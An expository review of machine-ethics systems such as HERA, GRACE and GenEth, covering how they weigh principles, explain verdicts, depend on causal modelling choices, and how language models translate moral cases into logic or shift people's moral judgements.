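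Weighing theories by their probability is difficult because they may not share a scale. Suppose that the robot considering a lie to Mr. Smith gives utilitarianism a probability of 0.6 and double effect 0.4. The utilitarian scores are +4 for lying and −5 for refraining. Double effect forbids the lie but doesn't give it a number. If lying scores −10 under double effect and refraining scores 0, the weighted total is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6 for lying and 0.6 × (−5) = −3 for refraining, so the robot lies. If lying scores −20 instead, its total falls to −5.6 and the robot refrains. The verdict changes at a score of −13.5, and neither theory provides a reason to choose a number above or below that. Even the utilitarian numbers aren't fixed, because multiplying them all by ten would leave every utilitarian verdict the same but move the turning point to −135.

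The robot could avoid the problem by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, which would be the lie, with a probability of 0.6. But it would then treat a slight wrong and a terrible one alike. HERA doesn't combine its principles, so it needs no common scale, but it also gives no overall answer when they disagree.

### Two patients and one robot

The methods differ most clearly when no option is better than another. Suppose two patients stop breathing at the same moment, the robot can reach only one, and nothing distinguishes them.

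| Method | What someone must supply | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| HERA's separate verdicts | a set of principles, and a person to ask | each of its four original principles permits saving either patient |
| Dennis and colleagues' ranking | a rank for every concern | the two plans are equally ethical, and the agent carries out one of them |
| MARS | layers of values, and scores | the options tie in every layer |
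| Baum and colleagues' hierarchy | a rank for every principle | no option is permissible if each patient's emergency has its own principle of equal rank |
| GRACE | rules, priorities and an advisor | both rescues are permissible, and the decision-making module picks one |
| Jiminy | each party's norms, and rules of precedence | the patients' arguments attack each other, so it needs a rule of precedence |
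| Expected choiceworthiness | a probability for each theory, and a common scale | the options tie if each theory treats the patients equally |

Baum and colleagues leave open what a machine should do when no option is permissible. They note that designers who want a machine that never stops must choose principles that always leave at least one option permissible. They also mention a more lenient definition, under which an option is permissible if at least one of the top-ranked principles permits it. The robot could then save either patient.

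A coin toss would be fair to these two patients because their claims are equal, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to call for help for the man in the park. In both cases, GRACE lists two permissible action types without ranking them. If the designers want the machine to pick at random in the first case and alert a person in the second, they have to record whether the rules are unranked because the claims are equal or because nobody has compared them yet.

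## How does the system explain its verdict, and does the explanation help?

A program that has checked an action against a formula can always print the formula as its explanation. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for one person, and a bystander could divert it towards another. HERA's do-no-harm formula for this case has four if–then parts, one for each person's death and one for each person's survival. If HERA permits the bystander to do nothing, the formula is an accurate record of what the program checked. But a reader still has to work out which parts mattered, and the formula gets longer with every consequence in the model.

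Lindner and Möllney therefore added a component to HERA that searches the formula for the few facts that settled the verdict.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

HERA first grounds the principle by writing out its formula for the actions and consequences in the situation model. It then extracts two kinds of reason from the formula.

- A **sufficient reason** is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Logicians call it a prime implicant.
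- A **necessary reason** is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been different. Logicians call it a prime implicate.

Suppose a club admits people who have a ticket and either a passport or a driving licence. "Ticket and passport" is a sufficient reason for admission, and so is "ticket and licence". The necessary reasons are "ticket" and "passport or licence".

HERA finds the sufficient reasons by using a solver to list every combination of true and false statements that satisfies the principle. It discards combinations that make no sense, such as those in which a fact is both good and bad. It then removes statements from each remaining combination for as long as the rest still guarantee the verdict. It finds the necessary reasons by identifying the minimal sets of facts that would guarantee the opposite verdict and negating them.

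In the trolley case, person 1 is on the main track and person 2 is on the side track. A bystander can pull the lever (a1) or refrain (a2). Person 1 dies if the bystander doesn't pull it (d1 := ¬a1), and person 2 dies if he does (d2 := a1). Each death has a utility of −1 and each survival +1.

If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives. The parts of the formula about person 1's survival and person 2's death drop out, because an action can't cause something that doesn't happen. This leaves

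(Bad(d1) → ¬Causes(a2, d1)) ∧ (Bad(¬d2) → ¬Causes(a2, ¬d2)).

Each part is true if the fact isn't bad or if refraining doesn't cause it. Two ways of satisfying each part give four candidates for a sufficient reason. (The published list has misprints in the last two.)

| Facts that would make refraining permissible | True in this case? |
|---|---|
| It causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival | yes |
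| It doesn't cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival isn't bad | yes |
| It doesn't cause person 2's survival, and person 1's death isn't bad | no |
| Neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival is bad | no |

HERA cites only the candidates that are true in the model, so it produces two sentences explaining why refraining is permissible. The first is that refraining causes neither the death nor the survival. The second is that refraining doesn't cause the death and the survival isn't bad.

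The verdict would have been different if person 1's death were bad and refraining had caused it. The death is bad, so HERA omits that condition and reports only that refraining must not cause the death. The verdict would also have been different if person 2's survival were bad and refraining had caused it. Neither condition is true, so HERA keeps both and reports that person 2's survival must not be both bad and caused by refraining. This second statement is correct, but hardly anyone would have wondered about it.

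### Choosing the reason to cite

Lindner and Möllney use an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie to remove such remarks. According to Mackie, when people say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that it was an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set of conditions. The short circuit was insufficient because something flammable also had to be nearby, and the set was unnecessary because the house could have caught fire in another way. The initials of the four adjectives give the INUS condition its name.

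HERA explains a verdict by finding a necessary reason whose parts all belong to a single sufficient reason. In the trolley case, only one reason meets this condition, and HERA's explanation is that refraining is permissible because "refraining does not cause the death of person 1". The reason it gives may also be sufficient by itself. Under the intrinsic-value principle, the only relevant fact is that refraining isn't bad, which is both necessary and sufficient, so HERA would have no explanation if it required the reason to be insufficient by itself.

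To explain why pulling the lever is forbidden, HERA negates the formula and repeats the procedure. It finds one sufficient reason, that person 2's death is bad and that pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two facts is also a necessary reason, so HERA can cite either.

These sentences are short and clear, but the one about refraining is not very informative about this trolley case. Refraining never causes anything in HERA's models, so the sentence only restates a modelling convention. Someone who believes the bystander causes the death by standing there learns that HERA's designers disagree, but not why.

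The method also has trouble with an action that has two bad effects. Suppose pulling the lever kills both people. Each death is enough to forbid pulling, so neither is necessary. The necessary reasons all take the form "either … or …", such as "pulling causes person 1's death or person 2's death", and none is part of a sufficient reason. HERA then has no INUS reason to cite and must use another kind. Philosophers call this overdetermination and tend to illustrate it with unusual cases, such as a victim who is both poisoned and shot, but here it arises whenever an action has two separate bad effects, which is common.

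Krarup and colleagues have a better way to word such reasons for plans. If a plan contains two bad actions, their program takes one fact from each sufficient reason and states that the plan is impermissible because both actions are bad. The user learns that she would have to remove both to make the plan permissible. Applied to the two deaths, the same step would give "pulling causes both deaths" as one answer, which is what most people would say.

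Explaining a verdict can take much longer than reaching it, because the number of sufficient reasons may grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Lindner and Möllney report that HERA explains very quickly why refraining is permissible under the do-no-harm principle, but needs several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to do so under double effect. That is too slow for a conversation, although a robot that stores its situation models in advance, as IMMANUEL does, could store the explanations with them.

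### Proofs, precedents and arguments

A theorem prover can supply a proof that lists every premise and step. Few patients or nurses would want to read one, but it can reveal that a verdict rests on something other than what the designer intended. For example, Singh's printed proof about lying never uses the assumption about trust that it is supposed to rest on. If a program had instead explained the verdict in a fluent sentence about trust, the explanation would have been easier to read but would have hidden this problem.

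A system can use precedent to explain a rule learned by GenEth. If a car takes control from a driver who is slightly over the speed limit, it could cite the training case behind the clause about speed, in which a driver greatly exceeds the limit without an excuse. The driver could then point out that his case is much milder. He would have less to argue with if the car cited only the clause, which just compares scores.

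In GRACE, the reasons come from the advisor's corrections. Jahn and colleagues define a reason as a fact that counts for or against an action, so the AI therapist that reports a danger can cite foreseeable harm. But the reasons explain only which types of action were permissible. If the therapist was permitted either to report the danger or to respect the patient's wish, the reasons don't explain why the decision-making module picked one over the other.

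Baum and colleagues want explanations to be a by-product of the decision. Their hospital robot doesn't know how urgent a request is, so it builds an argument from each possibility. For example, if the patient needs resuscitating, a principle applies that permits only answering the request. The robot weighs these arguments to reach its decision and stores them. Someone with the same information could follow the arguments to the same decision.

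Explanations matter because a machine with incomplete information can behave reasonably and still look bad. Suppose a robot goes to recharge because a request is almost certainly for a glass of water. If the patient turns out to have needed resuscitating, a witness sees only that the robot left. Baum and colleagues conclude that good behaviour isn't enough to earn justified trust. They leave open how to turn the stored arguments into an explanation for users. They also note that arguments constructed afterwards for a black box's decision might be rationalisations rather than the real reasons.

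### Why this plan rather than that one?

People often want to know why a machine did one thing rather than another. Krarup and colleagues let users ask such questions about plans. In their example, a railway conductor uses a planner that follows the do-no-harm principle. The planner leaves the lever alone even though five people will die, and the conductor asks why it didn't pull the lever. The program produces its answer in four steps.

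1. It adds a requirement to the planning task that the plan must include pulling the lever.
2. It looks for a plan that meets both this requirement and the do-no-harm principle. There is none.
3. It drops the principle and searches again, which produces the plan of pulling the lever.
4. It extracts the necessary reasons for the verdicts on both plans and presents them together.

The conductor learns that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the five deaths, and that pulling is impermissible because it causes the one death. He can then ask about other actions, or about the same action under another principle. His questions can only be about which actions the plan includes and their order.

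In the example, he asks again under utilitarianism. The program replies that refraining is permissible under the do-no-harm principle and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism, because "five saved lives is better than one saved life". Both statements are true, but together they suggest that he may do either. They omit that utilitarianism forbids refraining. A better answer would give each principle's verdict on each plan.

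### Can people predict the next verdict?

If an explanation helps someone understand a principle, she should be able to predict the system's verdict on a new case. Krarup and colleagues tested this in an online experiment. They recruited 300 people and analysed 245 responses, excluding people who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Everyone read about the switch case and a robot's verdict on it, with a reason based on the intrinsic-value, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle. Half the versions covered only pulling the lever, and the other half also covered refraining. Each participant then read about the footbridge case and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four conclusions: that pushing the man is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is.

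The predictions depended strongly on the principle behind the explanation. People who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than the other groups did. Two groups had read the same verdict, that pulling the lever is permissible, but with different reasons. One group read that pulling a lever isn't inherently bad, and the other that saving five lives is better than saving one. Their predictions about the push differed significantly, so the reason must have caused the difference.

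The explanations that also covered refraining did not work significantly better. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make the comparison themselves. The do-no-harm principle came closest to an exception. Under it, people who had read about both options were somewhat more inclined to predict that the robot would permit refraining (p = 0.065). This makes sense, since "pulling the lever causes a death" doesn't tell people whether the robot would permit letting five people die.

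The experiment tested only one new case, and the explanation alone didn't determine the answer. The statement that pulling a lever isn't inherently bad doesn't imply that pushing a man is, so people who predicted that the robot would object to the push had to assume that its designers shared their view of pushing. That assumption works for the footbridge, but it would fail for an action that the designers had scored in an unexpected way. More complicated principles may also need to be explained themselves. Krarup and colleagues give the doctrine of double effect and Kant's formula of universal law as examples.

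### Do explanations change people's minds?

Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017), in *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, had people talk with IMMANUEL about whether lying was permissible in a given situation. The robot first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with whichever side the participant had taken, and finally asked for a justification. Participants who tended towards utilitarian judgements were at first more certain of their view than those who tended towards duty-based ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Both groups included people who defended lying and others who opposed it. Because the arguments varied so much, Lindner et al. conclude that social robots need finer-grained representations of moral reasons.

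People may blame a robot more for its decision if it expresses uncertainty. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video in which a robot explained a dilemma and its decision, either with certainty or without. Participants who didn't already know the dilemma blamed the uncertain robot more for the same action. According to the abstract in *Felix Lindner Publications*, the uncertainty had less effect on how wrong they thought the action was. A later paper with the same title covers two experiments and reports the same pattern of blame. A manufacturer that cares about its reputation would have a reason to make its robots sound more certain than they are.

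The largest effects come from language models. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged each dilemma after discussing it. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten it would not, so both theories reject the act. A person who rejects harm in both sets has a strong deontological inclination, while one who accepts it only when the outcome is better has a strong utilitarian one.

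The first experiment had 124 participants, who judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The second had 274 participants in the United States, including a control group that didn't talk to a model. The table gives the differences between groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Deontological inclination | Utilitarian inclination |
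|---|---|---|
| Deontological vs utilitarian model, during the discussions | +0.90 | −0.98 |
| The same groups two weeks later | +0.53 | −0.73 |
| Deontological model vs control group | +0.77 | −0.75 |
| Utilitarian model vs control group | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

Participants in the second experiment also rated 11 policies that the models had not been set up to discuss. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological model, by strengthening people's deontological inclination, made them less willing to vote for each of these policies. They attribute this to a greater reluctance to endorse any change that might violate a moral value. The shift was not toward the political left or right, since the policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, firearm restrictions and the death penalty. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind.

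It is less clear that people's moral outlook changed as deeply as Lyu and colleagues believe. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may simply have remembered their conclusions. No group talked to a model without a moral programme, so the study does not show how much of the change was due to the principles and how much to discussing the dilemmas. The models also argued back and forth with people, which is very different from a robot giving a one-sentence reason. Still, the two models moved people in different directions by the same method, so the fact that an explanation convinces people is no evidence that its reason is good.

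### Explanation and justification

An explanation is faithful if it cites what produced the verdict. A system that derives its verdicts formally can guarantee this by taking its reasons from the same formula and model that it used to reach the verdict. A faithful explanation may still be hard to understand, and it may be a poor moral justification.

How easy the explanation is to understand depends partly on the listener. Lindner and Möllney point out that someone who doesn't know the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death is a reason against pulling the lever. HERA can't answer, because its search for reasons stops at the principle. In the thesis on which the method is based, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien*, Möllney (2019) argues that explanations should match people's intuitions because such explanations are easier to follow.

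However, an explanation can match people's intuitions without justifying the verdict. In Möllney's model of the lying robot, the act of lying has a utility of −1, so under the intrinsic-value principle HERA would explain that the lie is impermissible because lying is bad. Most people would agree, but "bad" here means only that someone assigned the act a negative utility. IMMANUEL raises a similar problem because it can defend several views. It can correctly derive opposite verdicts on the lie to Mr. Smith, but at most one of those derivations can justify what the robot does.

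Some explanations give the wrong kind of reason. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. If the visitor explained that visiting isn't bad, or that it causes no harm, the friend would be hurt, because she hoped to hear that he cared about her. The do-no-harm and intrinsic-value principles can explain only why nothing counts against an action. A care robot that keeps a lonely patient company also needs to explain what counts in favour of doing so.

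An explanation can be a terrible justification and still help developers find errors. If HERA's code contained the reversed sign from the misprinted definition of "bad", its do-no-harm verdicts on this trolley case would stay the same, so testing the verdicts alone would not reveal the error. But HERA would explain that pulling the lever is forbidden because person 1's survival is bad and pulling the lever causes it, and developers could spot the error from that.

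## How much of the verdict depends on how the case is described?

Most entries in a situation model are judgment calls, unlike a reversed sign, which is a bug that a developer knows how to correct once it is found. The modeler has to decide whether pulling a lever is bad in itself, whether "the boat sinks" needs its own variable, and how to represent doing nothing. A reasonable person could decide differently, and changing one such entry is often enough to reverse the verdict under the same principle.

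### Is the act bad in itself?

Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that the intrinsic-value principle forbids pulling the lever if the modeller gives the pull a utility of −1 instead of 0. In the version with five people on the main track, double effect then forbids it too, because its first condition is that the act isn't bad.

In the published planning models, the intrinsic-value principle permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man off the bridge only because Lindner and colleagues gave the push a negative utility, assuming that pushing is "inherently morally bad". They deliberately don't require an act's value to match the value of its effects, since on a duty-based view an act can be bad regardless of its effects.

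If pushing had a utility of 0, like pulling, the intrinsic-value principle would permit it, and double effect would forbid it only because the man's death is a means. The modeller can also remove this obstacle by replacing "dead on the track" with two variables, one for where the man is and one for whether he is alive, and giving a negative utility only to his death. His death is then a side effect, as in other examples of the closeness problem. The final state has a utility of −1 + 5 = 4, and double effect permits the push.

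The second description is better by the standards of causal modelling. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes a homeowner whose front door opens only if he pushes hard, while any push sets off the alarm. A variable that records only whether he pushed hard can't express both facts, so the model needs a third value for a gentle push. The footbridge model likewise lacks a value for a man who is on the track and alive, and adding it makes the model more accurate but the verdict worse.

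### Did the throw cause the death?

HERA's double-effect principle permits the crew of an overloaded boat to throw the biggest person overboard. Lindner and colleagues admit that this seems to break the principle's ban on using bad means to achieve a good end. They reply that the throw isn't a but-for cause of his death, since he would have drowned anyway when the boat sank.

The same weakness in the but-for test also excuses shooting a man already dying of poison. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

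Under Halpern's definition, X is a cause of Y if

1. X and Y both happened,
2. there is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if they are held at the values they actually had, changing X makes Y false, and
3. X contains nothing superfluous.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause because, whichever facts we hold fixed, whether the bottle breaks doesn't depend on it.

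In the boat model, the biggest person dies (c2) if the crew throw him overboard (a1) or the boat sinks (c1), so c2 := a1 ∨ c1. When the crew throw him overboard, the boat stays afloat, so c1 is false. If we hold c1 at false and change a1 to false, c2 becomes false and he lives. Throwing him overboard therefore causes his death under Halpern's definition.

| | But-for test | Halpern's definition |
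|---|---|---|
| Does the throw cause his death? | no | yes |
| Do-no-harm verdict on the throw | permissible | forbidden |
| Double-effect verdict on the throw | permissible | permissible |

The double-effect verdict stays the same even if the throw causes the death, so it doesn't depend on the reason that Lindner and colleagues give. The death still isn't a means, because the boat would float even if the man survived. Counting his death lowers the total value of the consequences from +3 to +2, which is still above zero. The do-no-harm verdict, however, depends entirely on how "cause" is defined.

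Halpern's definition is itself sensitive to the choice of variables. If the modeller leaves out the sinking and records only that the biggest person dies under both options, there is nothing useful to hold fixed, so the throw is no longer a cause and the do-no-harm principle permits it again. Halpern gives a similar example in which an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Flipping the switch doesn't cause the train's arrival if a single variable records which track it takes, but does if "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, because one can then hold fixed that the train didn't go left.

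Halpern deals with this in a refined version of the definition, which ignores worlds less normal than the actual one, such as a world where the switch points left and the train doesn't go left. This might also clear the crew, since an overloaded boat that stays afloat is abnormal too. But Halpern and Hitchcock note that "normal" can refer to statistics, social conventions or moral obligations. Throwing a passenger into the sea is not normal in the moral sense, so how the two worlds compare depends on which sense the modeller uses. A modeller who uses the moral sense has already made a moral judgement in order to find out what caused what.

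The case of the poisoned man who is shot raises the same questions. If the model includes a variable for whether the poison killed him, the shot is a cause of death under Halpern's definition. If the model has only "shot", "poisoned" and "dead", the shot and the poison are a cause together, but neither is one alone. The do-no-harm formula covers only single causes, so it would still permit the shot. Two earlier definitions by Halpern and Judea Pearl count the shot as a cause even in the smaller model, because they let us imagine that there was no poison. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right, and aims only to show that his is useful.

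### What does doing nothing cause?

Lindner and colleagues mark double effect as not applicable to refraining in their table, but they call refraining permissible in their text, and their formula, read literally, forbids it. In their example of a robot considering a lie to Mr. Smith, the lie is forbidden, so if refraining is permissible, the robot must be honest. If the doctrine doesn't apply to refraining, it rules out the lie but doesn't settle whether the robot may refrain. If refraining is forbidden, the robot has no permissible option.

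The difficulty comes from the separate variable for refraining, a2, which appears in no equation. Lindner and colleagues use it because, with three or more options, "he doesn't throw the switch" could also mean that he does something else. With only two options, ¬a1 would be enough. If ¬a1 replaces a2 in the switch case and nothing else changes, refraining causes five deaths and one survival, worth −5 + 1 = −4, and double effect forbids it because it does more harm than good. The do-no-harm principle also forbids it, and since that principle already forbids throwing the switch, it leaves the bystander with no permissible option.

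### Could any fixed principle be right?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles at all, a view known as particularism. His main argument is that reasons are holistic. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes him as saying that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side". Suppose Mr. Smith and his robot play a card game that involves bluffing. Giving him a false belief about its hand is part of playing properly, and refusing to bluff would spoil his evening. Creating a false belief, which counted against the lie about the junkyard, now counts in favour of the action.

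*Moral Particularism*, Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of principle. An absolute principle says that every action with some feature, such as breaking a promise, is wrong overall. A contributory principle says only that the feature counts against the action, which may still be right because of its other features. HERA's do-no-harm principle is absolute, while the duties in GenEth are contributory, like Ross's. Holism threatens both kinds because it denies that a feature always counts in the same direction, which even a contributory principle assumes. This assumption is built into GenEth, since each of its duties is to minimise or maximise one feature.

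HERA can keep the principle "cause nothing bad" fixed only because a person judges the features afresh in every case, which is how particularists think moral judgement works. The principle doesn't specify what is bad, so a modeller can give a false belief −1 in the lying case and +1 in the card game. A robot that built its own models would need a rule for assigning these values, and Dancy's objection would apply to that rule.

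One possible reply is to write exceptions into the principle. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, defenders of principles replace "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". But exceptions can have exceptions, and it is hard to know when the list of them is complete. For example, self-defence is a poor excuse for killing an attacker whom one could have locked out of the house.

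A system builder can also add a feature g, meaning that a bluffing game is in progress, and define wrongful deception as d := c1 ∧ ¬g, where c1 is the false belief. If d has a utility of −1 and c1 has 0, the same utilities work for both the junkyard lie and the card game. (A +1 for the fun of the game could go on another variable.) Some of Dancy's critics similarly argue that the reasons in his examples aren't ultimate. On this view, a false belief matters only when it betrays someone's trust, and betrayal always counts against an action.

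Default rules offer a better reply because one rule can suspend another. A robot could have a rule against saying false things and a second rule that suspends the first during a bluffing game. The falsity of a statement is then a reason not to make it outside the game but not during it, although the rules are the same in both cases. So reasons can be holistic even if a fixed set of rules produces every verdict, and Dancy needs a further argument to show that no finite set would be enough. A fairly short list might be enough for a care robot with a narrow job. But the rule about games works only if the description of the case mentions the game.

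### Networks that sort cases without written rules

Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how people classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the idea by training networks on moral cases. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses simple recurrent networks, which process a case one piece at a time, to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion. It gives an important role to "surveyable" standards, which are attempts of limited length and complexity to state how cases resemble one another.

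*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) examines how a trained network internally arranges cases by similarity as it learns to classify them. Guarini interprets this arrangement as structured by implicit contributory reasons. If he is right, a network can learn something like a principle that nobody wrote down.

This doesn't refute particularism, since a network trained on cases that happen to follow contributory principles could be expected to learn them. But it does weaken Dancy's appeal to networks, because the ability to classify cases without stating a principle isn't evidence that no principle is being used. Networks are also a poor substitute for explicit rules if the aim is to justify a verdict. Guarini notes that the network cannot represent its reasons or give them to anyone, and suggests that a separate process could use the similarities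 it finds between cases to reason from one to another.

### What should an auditor check?

In HERA's switch case, the do-no-harm principle forbids throwing the switch, but the intrinsic-value, utilitarian, Pareto and double-effect principles permit it. Each row below changes one part of the description.

| Change to the description | Verdicts on throwing the switch that change |
|---|---|
| Throwing the switch is worth −1 in itself | intrinsic-value and double effect now forbid it |
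| The one person's life or death counts for 6 instead of 1 | utilitarian and double effect now forbid it |
| The bystander also intends the one person's death | double effect now forbids it |
| The five survive only because the one person dies | double effect now forbids it |
| The one person will die whatever the bystander does | do-no-harm now permits it |
| The bystander could also derail the trolley without hurting anyone | utilitarian and Pareto now forbid it |

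Double effect appears in four of the six rows because it depends on more factors than the other principles do. This is part of its appeal, but it also means an auditor has more to check.

Nobody can measure whether an act is worth 0 or −1, but an auditor can ask who chose the number and why similar acts have different numbers in different models. Intentions are just as hard to verify. HERA requires only that the list of intentions be consistent, include the action itself, and otherwise contain only things the action influences.

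Causal links are easier to test. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct. The choice of variables remains partly subjective, as *Causes and Explanations* also acknowledges, but it is open to criticism. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether the causal verdict changes as more variables are added. If it keeps changing, a lawyer could fairly object to any one version of the model. If it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the version at which it stabilized. In the boat case, an auditor using Halpern's definition should therefore be wary of a model without a variable for the sinking, because adding that variable reverses the verdict.

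Missing options are the hardest to spot, because nothing in the file shows that they are missing. HERA's explanations don't reveal them, since they include only facts already in the model. Its double-effect and do-no-harm principles don't compare options, so double effect permits throwing the switch even when the bystander could have derailed the trolley harmlessly.

In the lying case, the robot can only lie or refrain. Suppose it could also talk honestly with Mr. Smith about his health and persuade him to exercise. This option would score +5, compared with +4 for the lie, and would bring the same benefit without the false belief. The utilitarian and Pareto principles both permit the lie when there are only two options, but they would forbid it if this third option were available. Judging whether such a conversation could work requires knowing Mr. Smith.

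## Can a language model describe the case or do the reasoning itself?

A language model has learned a great deal about people from text, including that patients resent lies and that a frank conversation sometimes works, though it has no information about Mr. Smith himself. Researchers use this general knowledge in two ways. Some have the language model translate a story into logic and leave the verdict to a solver. *Principles2Plan* similarly has a language model propose rules and a planner apply them. Other researchers have the language model read the case, weigh the considerations and state the verdict itself.

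### From a story to a proof

In 2024, Xin Quan, Marco Valentino, Louise Dennis and André Freitas combined a language model with a theorem prover to check and repair explanations written in English. Their system and its 2025 successor used only first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) extends the method to deontic logics from Benzmüller and colleagues' LogiKEy framework.

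Each test case consists of a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. In one case, the premise is that a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever, that one should respect others' autonomy, and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. The explanation is that the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but the patient isn't competent, so only the reason to treat remains.

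The system then goes through a loop.

1. The language model translates the three texts into formulas and sketches a proof.
2. The program checks the formulas for syntax errors and for contradictions, which would make any verdict provable, as in the data protection example.
3. The theorem prover Isabelle tries to derive the hypothesis from the premise and the explanation.
4. If the proof fails, the program reports the failed step to the language model, which rewrites the explanation. The loop then starts again, for up to three rounds.

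Most readers would accept the explanation about the feverish patient, but it doesn't state that a reason with nothing left against it creates an obligation. When the system used Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o filled this gap by adding a rule that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence if a refusal isn't autonomous. With the rule written as a conditional obligation, O(treat/refusal not autonomous), Isabelle could derive the duty to treat. The system found no valid explanation for this case in the other three logics.

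### Which logic works best?

Farjami and colleagues ran the system on 103 cases with GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both old when the paper appeared. Forty-seven of the cases concern medical ethics. The others test classical logic, common sense, assumptions that hold by default, and relations such as the one between obligation and permission. The table shows how often the system ended with a valid proof.

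| Logic | All cases, DeepSeek | All cases, GPT-4o | Medical ethics, DeepSeek | Medical ethics, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 43% | 40% | 15% | 13% |
| KD (standard deontic logic) | 77% | 78% | 68% | 77% |
| Åqvist's system E | 60% | 51% | 53% | 38% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 61% | 75% | 66% | 83% |

First-order logic has no operator for obligation, so even the step from "you must submit the assignment" to "you may submit it" needs an extra premise. But it did best on the ten common-sense cases, with 90% for DeepSeek and 80% for GPT-4o. It also led to few malformed formulas, with DeepSeek making syntax errors in 4% of cases, compared with 19% in Carmo and Jones's logic.

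The differences among the deontic logics are less certain. With GPT-4o, KD solved 80 of the 103 cases and Carmo and Jones's logic solved 77, but on medical ethics Carmo and Jones's logic solved 39 of 47 and KD solved 36. The test hardly covers KD's main weakness, duties that arise after a violation, because none of the dataset's categories is devoted to them. This may explain why KD did well here even though it failed once a company had processed data unlawfully.

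### Proving a verdict that someone has already chosen

The percentages don't measure how often the system reached the right verdict, because the hypothesis supplies the verdict in advance. Farjami and colleagues want to know what explains a given decision, and they state that they make no moral claim about how anyone should decide the cases.

The loop may change the explanation until the proof works, and the sentence it adds can contain the whole moral argument. In the fever case, anyone who opposes treating patients against their will would dispute the rule that GPT-4o added. MedEthEx learned a comparable rule, about refusals that aren't fully autonomous, from cases on which ethicists agreed, whereas GPT-4o wrote its rule to complete a proof.

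If the hypothesis had been that you ought not to treat, the language model could have added the premise that a refusal takes precedence even when the patient is confused, and Isabelle might have accepted that proof too. Running every case with the opposite hypothesis would show how often the system can prove either side. If it usually can, a successful proof is very weak evidence for a verdict.

The method is still useful for exposing unstated premises. A doctor who reads the repaired explanation can see that the verdict depends on a rule about non-autonomous refusals, and can reject that rule.

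### Does the encoding fit the story?

A solver takes only the encoding as input, so it can guarantee that the verdict follows from the encoding but not that the encoding fits the story.

To see how much this matters, suppose a language model had to write the causal agency model for the lie to Mr. Smith. In HERA's version, the lie gets him to exercise only through the false belief. A shorter translation could make both the belief and the exercise depend directly on the lie:

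- false belief := lie
- exercise := lie
- health := exercise

This summary looks reasonable, since the lie did get Mr. Smith to exercise, but it changes the verdict. When HERA tests what would happen without the false belief, he still exercises and is still healthy. The false belief is no longer a means to his health, so the principle of double effect permits the lie, which it forbids in the original model. Both translations are free of syntax errors and contradictions, and HERA's calculation is correct in both.

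A person could catch the mistake by asking whether Mr. Smith would have exercised if he hadn't believed the robot. A program could use the language model to generate several translations and compare the resulting verdicts. That would catch occasional mistakes, but not one that the language model makes every time.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, provide a real example of an encoding that doesn't fit. They wanted moral dilemmas for training a language model at Google DeepMind, and had a larger language model extract 185 of them from four nineteenth-century novels. The larger model wrote each dilemma as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. Z3, a solver that finds out whether a set of constraints can all be true together, then checked that

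1. P and D₁ can be true together,
2. P and D₂ can be true together, and
3. P, D₁ and D₂ can't all be true together.

So the agent can fulfil either duty but not both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

The sample encoding in the instructions to the larger model would have failed the second condition. It describes a man's theft of bread for a starving child in *Les Misérables*. P states that the child is starving, that the man has no legal way to get food and that he has stolen the bread. D₁ requires him to steal the bread if the child is starving, and D₂ requires him not to steal it. Because P already states that he stole it, nothing he does can satisfy D₂. Deleting that statement from P would make the encoding a proper dilemma.

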